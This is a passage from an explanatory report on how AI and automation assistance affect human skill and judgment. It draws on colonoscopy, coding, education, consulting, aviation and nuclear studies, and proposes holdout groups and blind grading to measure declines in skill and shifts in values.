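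In Norway the gap matters most for the less experienced doctors, who were still learning. On average, their procedures in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first. They might have been expected to improve over that time, though the evidence is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite one study in which trainees improved after about 140 supervised colonoscopies and another in which they stopped improving after 300. If similar doctors without AI had gone from 32% to 38% over the same period, a flat score among the doctors who used AI would mean 6 percentage points of never-skilling. If the others had also stayed at 32%, it would mean no harm. The trial's results can't show which is true, because each doctor served as their own control.

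A comparison group that had never used AI would not have shown why detection fell. In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may shift their attention when a tool reliably does part of the job. Doctors might watch each frame less closely and take more care to expose the whole bowel wall, or to judge which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues do not think this shift is harmful in itself, as long as the institution preserves the skills it needs when the tool fails or misleads. A clinic that wanted to know whether its doctors had shifted their attention in this way would have to score those other tasks as well, in both groups.

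In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials that pay careful attention to control conditions and changes in skill over time. Mori also worked on the Norwegian trial.

### Other evidence from medicine

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for about three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were better at detection even seemed to learn faster. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that their doctors worked both with and without detection software throughout, which makes it hard to separate the effects of using it from the skill doctors may have gained from it. Three years is also long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss. The researchers also say that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, population and method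 to support a firm conclusion. One study they cite, by Orzeszko and colleagues, reports that trainees who started out with detection software later performed better colonoscopies.

Radiology has much larger trials of AI, but they don't necessarily measure unaided skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected cancer in 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. This is good evidence for combining radiologists with software, but the trial didn't measure how well those radiologists would read mammograms alone after a few years of using it.

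Sánchez also covers experiments in which readers did much worse when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, but these show automation bias rather than lost skill. In a slightly more relevant experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If expecting help makes people less watchful, a low score soon after the tool is removed may partly reflect a habit of paying less attention, which could recover faster than lost knowledge. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraises, only the Polish one examines what doctors can do without AI after using it regularly.

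### Coding

Randomised trials outside medicine do have a comparison group that worked without AI from the start. Their weakness is that participants usually use AI for only minutes or hours.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

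The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.74). The AI group was not significantly faster, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

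The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The explanation is appealing, but they broke down the results by question type after the fact, on a small sample.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. The four who repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code scored lowest, at 24%, even though they took 31 minutes, longer than either of the other two groups.

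### Fractions, reading and school mathematics

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with 1,222 adults whom they recruited online. People in the AI group worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The whole session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Each pair of figures compares people who had just used AI with people who had not:

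| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI, but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, for this reason or for failing an attention check. The AI group therefore kept more people who were weak at fractions. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points, which is the more trustworthy figure for fractions.

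People cannot have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap must have other causes. Those without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems and seen corrections, while most of those with AI had asked it for the answers, so part of the gap is missed practice. Another part may be that people who had used AI were less willing to try. In all three experiments, the difference in skipped problems was about half the difference in solved ones, so giving up could account for up to half of the loss, although in the second experiment the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and professionals whose patients or careers are at stake might persist longer. Institutions that run unaided tests should still record blank answers separately from wrong ones, because a reviewer who has stopped trying needs different help from one who has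 lost the skill.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did better on the practice problems than pupils who practised unaided, but scored 17% lower on the exam, which they took without GPT-4. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have thought the tool was helping. Some pupils used a version that acted more like a tutor, which partly reduced the harm, according to Liu and colleagues.

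### Consulting

Management consultants who used AI for unfamiliar work were no worse off afterward than those who worked without it. For *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 Boston Consulting Group consultants in spring 2024 to use either ChatGPT or ordinary resources such as Google and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Of these, 573 started the experiment and 487 finished. Each consultant attempted two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and most had little or no coding experience.

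ChatGPT raised the consultants' scores by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on the statistics task and 18 on the prediction task. Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without it, and those who had used it did only as well as those who hadn't, so they had not learned more from the tasks. They had also become more confident that ChatGPT could solve problems that were beyond it.

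Unlike Shen and Tamkin's developers, the consultants who used AI did not learn less than those who worked without it. One possible reason is that the consultants without AI had little chance to learn either. They scored 63 points below professional data scientists on the coding task, and people who get stuck early may not pick up much. The researchers had also designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them by itself, which forced its users to think. But a modest difference in learning could easily have gone unnoticed, because the test had only five short questions and about half of the original consultants never finished, though the drop-out was similar in both groups.

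### Learning is not the same as loss

Most of these trials measured how well people learned new skills, not whether experts lost skills they had stopped practising, so most of them don't add to the Polish study as evidence that AI makes people lose their skills.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates skill a person already has from skill that is still forming, and notes that the distinction depends on the task as well as the person. Most of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had at least seven years of coding experience but were new to the Trio library. Their low quiz scores show that they learned less about Trio, not that they became worse at the programming they already knew.

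| Study | Skill | Use of AI before the unaided test | Group without AI over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Already held | About 3 months, on some days | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Already held by 6 doctors, still forming in 7 | Usually about 100 procedures or more | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | New | Up to 35 minutes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly already held | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
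| Bastani and colleagues | New | Practice sessions | Yes |
| Wiles and colleagues | New | Up to 3 hours | Yes |

None of these studies compares people who have an established skill and have used AI for months with a group working without AI. An institution that wants to know whether its experienced reviewers are losing their ability needs that comparison, and it will have to collect the evidence itself.

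The evidence about learning is much stronger, and it matters for experienced staff too. When a hospital buys a new treatment machine, even a dosimetrist with twenty years' experience is a beginner on it. If the AI tool is in use from the first day, she may never learn to plan for that machine by hand. Institutions should therefore pay particular attention to new recruits and to anyone whose work has recently changed.

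It is less clear how long the effects last. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks, and Liu and colleagues tested people moments after removing the AI. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would persist for hours or days, or whether daily use would make them larger or smaller. They cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses, but that result is about learning. The Norwegian trial is the only one here that followed people who were already experts for months after the AI was removed, and its results don't rule out a loss of about 5 percentage points.

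### Where no harm appeared

In several studies, some people who used AI did as well as those who hadn't. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked for hints solved 76% of the final problems, against 77% for people without AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%. Together with the results for developers who asked conceptual questions, this suggests letting people ask AI for explanations but discouraging them from asking it for solutions.

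The evidence for that rule is weaker than it looks, because people chose how to use the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes this point about Shen and Tamkin's trial, which randomly assigned who had the assistant but not how they used it. Liu and colleagues' data show how much comparing people by how they used the AI can mislead. In the AI group, 37 people said they had not used the AI at all. They had much the same experience as the group without AI, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for that group. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

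Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the tutoring version themselves, and that version still only reduced the harm. An institution that wants to rely on hints or explanations should test them the same way, by randomly assigning staff to versions and then testing everyone without AI.

Working professionals have sometimes done well too. When the AI assistant went down, the customer-support agents mentioned earlier still outperformed colleagues who had never used it, and the clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes even before seeing their tool's feedback. Both groups could learn from their tools, which kept showing them good answers or pointing out errors in work they had done themselves. Detection software in colonoscopy gives doctors less to learn from, because it marks a growth without showing them how to search for the next one.

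Older technology also gives some grounds for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. In most of the AI trials, the AI could do that part too, and the people who let it do so tended to score lowest when they worked without it.

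## Testing everyone without automation at intervals, as aviation and nuclear power do

An institution can let everyone use automation, have everyone practise without it, and test each person at intervals against a minimum standard, instead of keeping some people off automation. Airlines have worked roughly this way for decades, and nuclear plants follow similar rules.

Airlines would struggle to keep a separate group of pilots who never use an autopilot, because those pilots could not fly many ordinary routes. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot there, according to the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

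### What pilots have to fly by hand

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, issued a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations* after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA reasoned that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skill and could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low, but did not require them to.

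The binding rules are narrower. The *Pilot qualification* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Simulator landings count. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot, who acts as examiner, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot then certifies the pilot as proficient or asks for more.

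This rule does not require the pilot to make the landings by hand. The equivalent rule for charter flights, *Pilot qualifications*, at least requires the captain to have been "the sole manipulator of the flight controls". The omission has mattered little for take-offs because airliners have not been able to take off automatically, but that may change. In October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for an automated take-off system from Embraer. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it would be the first of its kind on a commercial passenger jet.

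Captains also take a proficiency check, normally at least once a year. *Appendix F to Part 121* of the same code lists what it must contain, including steep turns, recoveries from the edge of a stall, take-offs with a failed engine, and several kinds of landing. The appendix specifies manual control for only one item, an instrument approach with a failed engine. Pilots will fly some of the others by hand, but they must also show they can use the autopilot. The examiner may waive certain items, such as steep turns, for a pilot who is doing well.

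### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed their data on autopilot use. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and one of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

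One pilot who conducted the checks for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because it reduces the chance of a mistake while they are being graded. An institution that leaves an AI tool available during an unaided test should expect people to use it.

The inspector general recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain and demonstrate manual skill. The FAA agreed, and pointed to manoeuvres it had added to the training rules in 2013. The inspector general replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew these would be enough.

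Airlines now have to train pilots to fly several more manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed readings, and instrument departures and arrivals. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA told airlines that every training course should assess manual flying, and that pilots should at least periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), it suggested that airlines use flight data and test results to check whether their policies work.

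Both documents are advisory, so they do not require airlines to count or report hand flying. Both also warn against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. That warning is sensible, since a quota could push pilots into flying by hand in bad conditions. But without a quota or a count, an auditor who returned today might struggle to tell whether pilots fly by hand more than they did in 2016.

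### Which skills fade

Pilots seem to lose the cognitive skills needed for manual flight sooner than the handling skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Casner and colleagues also cite earlier research in which cognitive skills declined after four months without flying, while hand-eye skills lasted.

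Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of where they are and keep updating it, and that automation makes it easy for them to think about other things. In the paper, he and his colleagues suggest that cognitive skill may last longer in pilots who stay engaged while they supervise the automation. If so, how people work with a tool matters as well as how often they work without it. Reviewers of AI output have even more reason to worry than pilots, because nearly all their skill is cognitive.

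The experiment included no pilots who had flown without automation over the same years, so it cannot show whether the weaker pilots had lost these skills or had never been very good at them.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) had a larger sample and something closer to a comparison group. In a simulator, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, using raw instrument readings. The study divided them into four groups by rank and by whether they flew long-haul or short-haul routes. Long-haul pilots, who get fewer landings because they make only a few flights a month, flew the approach less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

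An earlier study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, also found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 pilots who flew a 45-minute approach and landing scenario. Gan and Gan cite a third simulator study, by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), which found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience.

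None of these studies assigned pilots to more or less practice. Haslbeck and Hörmann selected pilots at random, which made their sample more representative, but long-haul and short-haul pilots may still differ in age, career path and fatigue. Even so, the results give institutions good reason not to accept twenty years' experience as evidence that someone can still do the work unaided. They don't show how much practice is enough, which is presumably why the FAA is wary of quotas.

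Casner found that pilots' manual control held up, while Haslbeck and Hörmann found that it eroded. Both findings could be right, because a long-haul pilot may fly well enough to satisfy an examiner and still be less accurate than a short-haul colleague. That decline would show up in a comparison of the two groups but not in a pass-or-fail test.

### Reactor operators

Nuclear regulation requires a minimum amount of practice and regular testing. According to Gan and Gan, US rules 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59 require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence, which averages a little over four hours a week. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before resuming. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year,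 on a simulator where necessary.

The 40 supervised hours would be useful in other institutions too, because they give a reviewer who has fallen out of practice a defined way back and the institution doesn't have to decide each case from scratch. The minimum number of shifts is easier to audit than the FAA's encouragement, because it is clear whether someone worked a shift.

But an operator can spend those shifts watching a plant run normally, and Bainbridge warned that this does not maintain the skill needed to take over. Plants therefore have to rely mainly on the annual test and practice with abnormal events to maintain and check that skill. A hospital that copied only the shift rule would know that its dosimetrists had worked with the AI tool running, but not whether they could work without it.

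### Why a pass mark can miss a shared decline

A pass mark sets a minimum standard, so it works well for identifying individuals who fall below it but is much less sensitive to a decline that everyone shares.

Suppose the hospital sets a pass mark of 60% on its test of faulty treatment plans. Its 40 reviewers catch 78% on average without AI, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, so practically nobody fails. A few years later, AI use has lowered every reviewer's score by 8 points, so the average is 70%. The pass mark is now two standard deviations below the average, so about 2.3% of the 40 reviewers, or roughly one person, would fail and need retraining, even though all 40 have lost skill.

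A pass mark that depends on current performance would miss even that. If the hospital fails anyone who scores more than 10 points below the average, the pass mark falls from 68% to 60% as scores fall, and about one reviewer fails each time. Few institutions would write down such a rule, but an examiner who asks whether a candidate is as good as a normal colleague is applying it. The airline check leaves room for this because the Code of Federal Regulations requires both specific manoeuvres and "good judgment commensurate with a high level of safety", which the examiner has to interpret.

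Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and graded them against the standard for a US airline transport licence. On a five-point scale where 4 met the standard, the inspector general reports average scores from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns. Yet the pilots believed they were still highly skilled, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the study. Ranking the pilots only against one another would have hidden the shortfall, because half would have looked better than average.

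The sample was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots ten years earlier. The pilots fell short, but without a comparison group, their low scores do not show that automation was the cause.

An institution that needs to know whether a particular reviewer can work without AI next week should test that reviewer against a minimum standard, because comparing groups can't certify an individual. If it needs to know whether AI is making all its reviewers worse, it should use a reference group, for the same reason the colonoscopy studies needed one. Testing everyone also helps preserve the skill throughout the staff, through the practice and retraining that go with it, whereas a reference group preserves it only in its few members.

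The floor must also be higher than the minimum the work requires, because skill can fade between tests. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation loses 10% of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To keep its capability at 1 or above, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372, because three periods of loss come before the training helps. Similarly, a reviewer who only just passes today may soon fall below the level the hospital needs.

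### What keeps a standard fixed

The safest standards are physical quantities, because they don't change with how well other people perform. The FAA's *Pilot Training and Checking* (2016) recommends that a pilot in a steep turn hold altitude within 100 feet, speed within 10 knots, and bank angle within 5 degrees of 45. An institution should set such limits by what the job requires and should not relax them when too many people fail.

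If the test is to find errors, the minimum might be 75% of serious errors found with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. That number means little unless the cases stay equally difficult, but people will memorise cases they see every year. Aviation has this problem too. According to the FAA's 2022 guidance, many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. The FAA recommends adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without computed guidance or automatic thrust.

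A hospital could handle both problems by keeping a large secret bank of cases. Each year, it would give a random half of its reviewers some cases from earlier years and the other half new ones. If the two halves' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the new cases are probably harder or easier than the old ones, and the hospital can adjust for that.

Examiners' standards can change as well, particularly if they use AI in their own work. To check for this, an institution can keep recordings or written answers from before it adopted AI and mix them, unlabelled, into the examiners' current marking. If an answer that failed in 2024 passes in 2028, the standard has fallen.

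The institution should also keep every score, not just the passes and failures. In the example above, the average score would have shown the 8-point decline, which barely changed the pass rate. It should keep scores from first attempts in particular. The FAA lets a check pilot suspend a check, retrain the pilot on a failed manoeuvre and then retest that manoeuvre. The pilot's record has to show the initial failure, but anyone who counted only the final results would overestimate how many pilots were ready when they arrived for the check.

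### Work without agreed limits

Even aviation has trouble testing skills that it cannot measure in units such as feet and knots. Pilots spend most of a flight monitoring the automation, and a 1994 US accident study found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed. Yet the inspector general found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for the callouts pilots are supposed to make. When the inspector general recommended metrics, the FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

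Policy advice is even harder to test. A ministry whose analysts draft briefings with AI might set an annual test in which they write one without it. Two experienced officials could disagree, for sound reasons, about whether the same briefing is good enough. An analyst's result would therefore depend partly on who marked the briefing, so an analyst who failed could reasonably object, and managers would be reluctant to take anyone off the work for failing. It would also be hard to tell a slow decline in skill from the effect of a change of markers.

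The markers' taste is also likely to change. If they read AI-assisted briefings all year, they may come to expect the structure and tone that the tool produces. They could then mark down an unaided briefing for looking unfamiliar, or stop noticing when a briefing leaves out an option that the tool never suggests. Testing a pilot's steep turn avoids this problem because the examiner can check the pilot's altitude on an altimeter.

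The ministry can still set a minimum standard for part of the work. Industry experts told the inspector general's auditors that examiners could assess monitoring by testing whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path. The ministry could similarly give its analysts a draft with planted errors, such as a wrong cost figure, a misquoted statute or a missing legal duty, and count how many they find. That would test whether they can check a briefing, but not whether they would have recommended the right policy or whether a year of working with AI had changed what they consider right.

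## Measuring change in judgment and values, where there is no answer key

A reviewer who used to catch 78% of faulty treatment plans and now catches 70% has got worse at the job. An official who used to approve 40% of grant applications and now approves 52% may also have got worse, may have realised that some of the old refusals were unfair, or may be responding sensibly to a rise in rents. Nobody has a list of the correct grant decisions, so the 12-point rise alone can't show which of these happened.

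An unassisted holdout group helps separate the change associated with AI use from the change that would have happened anyway. Deciding whether the AI-related change is an error or an improvement requires a separate judgment about values.

### A fixed set of cases

Suppose the ministry in the earlier example also awards hardship grants, and its officials have to weigh an applicant's need against the risk of wasting public money. It could track their judgment like this:

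1. Before adopting AI, the ministry collects a few hundred past applications and removes the names. It keeps mostly those on which experienced officials disagree, because an application that everyone would approve can't reveal a change of view. It then deals them at random into sets of 30, which makes the sets comparable on average even though nobody knows the right answers.
2. It assigns officials at random to the exposed group or the holdout. Every official judges one set alone, without AI, and writes down a verdict and the main reasons for it.
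3. Every six or twelve months, each official judges a set that he or she has not seen before. Different officials get the sets in different orders, so that an unusually sympathetic set can't pass for a change of heart.
4. The ministry subtracts the holdout's change from the exposed group's change.

The exposed officials work without the tool during these tests, because verdicts reached with it would mix their own views with its recommendations. The ministry should also track the real decisions officials make with the tool, since those affect applicants, but it should report them separately.

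Here are some invented approval rates:

| | Before AI | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Holdout | 40% | 46% | +6 |

change tied to AI use = (52 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 6 points

The other 6 points may come from events, such as a recession that made everyone more sympathetic. They may also come from spillover, if officials in the holdout read briefings that their colleagues drafted with AI, or argue with those colleagues. If events explain the holdout's whole rise, AI use raised approval by 6 points, but if spillover explains 4 points of the holdout's rise, the full effect of AI on the exposed group is 10 points. Spillover will therefore usually make the comparison understate what AI has done.

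The ministry can't distinguish the two explanations from overall approval rates, but breaking them down can give clues. If approval rose by 9 points among holdout officials who share an office with AI users and by 3 among those who don't, spillover is a likely cause. If it rose mainly for applications about rent arrears in a year when rents jumped, events are more likely.

### What to record besides the average

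An unchanged average can hide a lot. Suppose 40% of officials approve each of ten applications. The chance that two randomly chosen officials agree on an application is 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Two years later, 85% approve four of the applications and 10% approve the other six. The average is still 40%, but two officials now agree 79% of the time. The ministry should therefore record at least four other things:

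- Spread of opinion: how often two members of the same group agree, as in the calculation above.
- Agreement with the AI's own verdicts: the ministry runs the tool on every test case and checks whether exposed officials have moved towards its answers more than the holdout has.
- Reasons: officials may approve the same applicants as before on different grounds, for instance because the paperwork is complete and no longer because the need is great. People who don't know which group wrote the reasons should sort them.
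- Willingness to overrule: everyone gets some unsigned draft recommendations that contradict what most officials decided before adoption, and the ministry counts how many they reject. A person should write the drafts, so that the holdout stays free of AI.

More agreement is often good, because an applicant's result shouldn't depend on who reviews the file. But it does harm where an institution relies on several people to catch one another's mistakes. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their scores reduces error about as much as averaging the scores of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. Eight people are then equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, but only 2.6 at 0.3.

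Language models already have this problem. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight models review 1,404 conference papers. Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. An official who has come to think like the tool might look equally normal, and the ministry would notice the loss only by comparing officials with one another.

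### Blind cross-grading

The ministry can also have each group grade the other's decisions without knowing whose they are. It mixes the two groups' decisions, removes anything that identifies the writer, and asks officials from both groups to mark each one out of ten for how well it treats the applicant and the public. No official marks his or her own decisions. The results might look like this:

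| | Exposed group's decisions | Holdout's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from the exposed group | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Marks from the holdout | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Here each group prefers its own decisions, which suggests that their standards have diverged. If both groups had given the exposed group higher marks, the ministry could reasonably conclude that AI use had improved that group's decisions by a standard both groups still share. If both had preferred the holdout's decisions, that would mean exposed officials could still recognise better decisions but had stopped making them. The ministry should then look into haste or lost skill before it worries about values.

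A large experiment on political writing shows how to keep graders blind. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and edited an AI-written one until it reflected their view. Then 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing which kind they were reading. Because the same people produced both kinds, differences between writers could not explain differences in the ratings.

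Graders can still go wrong in predictable ways, such as rewarding length. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers gave better marks to longer reviews. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews padded without adding anything useful. To limit this bias, the ministry could have officials put every decision in the same short form, with a verdict and up to three one-sentence reasons.

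Another mistake is to grade without studying the case. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) criticises a study for having former editors choose between human and AI reviews of papers they had not read as closely as a reviewer would. The study also used ChatGPT as a judge, and Li cites the objection that AI systems think alike. An AI grader is especially unsuitable for comparing the groups' judgment and values, since it would probably favour whichever group had become more like the AI in these respects.

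### Experiments on opinion

There is good experimental evidence that AI can change people's opinions while it helps them write. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in the post, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

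Some of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports that people again moved towards the AI's position, in what they wrote and in a survey. They moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions did so. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

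To measure this influence, an institution therefore has to ask staff for their own views and compare their answers with those of people who saw no AI suggestions. It can't measure the influence by logging how often staff accept the AI's text.

These experiments used deliberately slanted assistants and measured attitudes right after the writing task. In 2023 the researchers were still studying how long the effect lasts. A year of daily use might cause a larger shift, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions.

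In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them an assistant without a deliberate slant, the older model GPT-4o mini. People who had it write much of the text took a neutral position 69% more often than people without it. But people chose how much to use it, and those who had no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. The 28 who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like the control group's. The study measured what the essays argued, which may differ from what their writers believed.

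### Experiments on variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories and let some of them get story ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated the stories by people with this option as more creative, but those stories were also more like one another. A manager who read one story at a time would have seen only the improvement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which Doshi and Hauser co-wrote, reports the same pattern in later studies, including one of humorous caption contests.

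*Doom Researching* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 results from 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant loss of variety on average. The loss was larger in tasks that limited what people could sensibly say, as most official decisions do, than in tasks that let their minds wander.

People's writing can also become more similar even if their thinking does not. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site. The wording of the code had become more alike, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. An institution that measured only the wording of its staff's reports could wrongly conclude that their judgment had converged, which is a good reason to compare their verdicts and reasons.

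Only one of these experiments followed people for weeks after they stopped using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. Everyone also did tasks without it the day before, the day after, and about a month later. For the final task, the students listed unusual uses for a sponge.

The students who used ChatGPT produced more creative ideas while they had it. Afterwards their creativity fell back to roughly the control group's level, but their ideas stayed more alike. The researchers measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two answers have the same meaning. Before anyone used ChatGPT, average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the control group. A month later it was 0.39 and 0.33. The ministry's formula gives (0.39 − 0.35) − (0.33 − 0.36) = 0.07.

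The control group was essential because the similarity of its answers varied between 0.30 and 0.48 over the five middle days, presumably because some tasks invite more varied answers. Without that group, nobody could have distinguished a lasting effect of ChatGPT from an effect of the sponge task. The result rests on one short task and 61 students, so it justifies testing whether the effect persists at work, but not assuming that it does.

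### Peer review

Academic conferences offer the closest thing to an institutional test. Several reviewers score the same paper and give their reasons, and there is no answer key.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. They estimated from word frequencies which papers and reviews were AI-assisted. At ICLR, where reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for papers written without AI help and 0.63 points for papers written with it. AI-assisted reviewers seemed to be favouring AI-assisted papers.

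They then compared reviews of the same paper, and most of the favouritism disappeared. The two gaps became 0.24 and 0.34 points, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. To find out why, they used one randomly chosen human review to sort papers by quality and compared the remaining reviews. For papers that this review had scored 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous. For better papers, the gap was almost zero. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, so they benefited more from a leniency that applied to weak papers in general.

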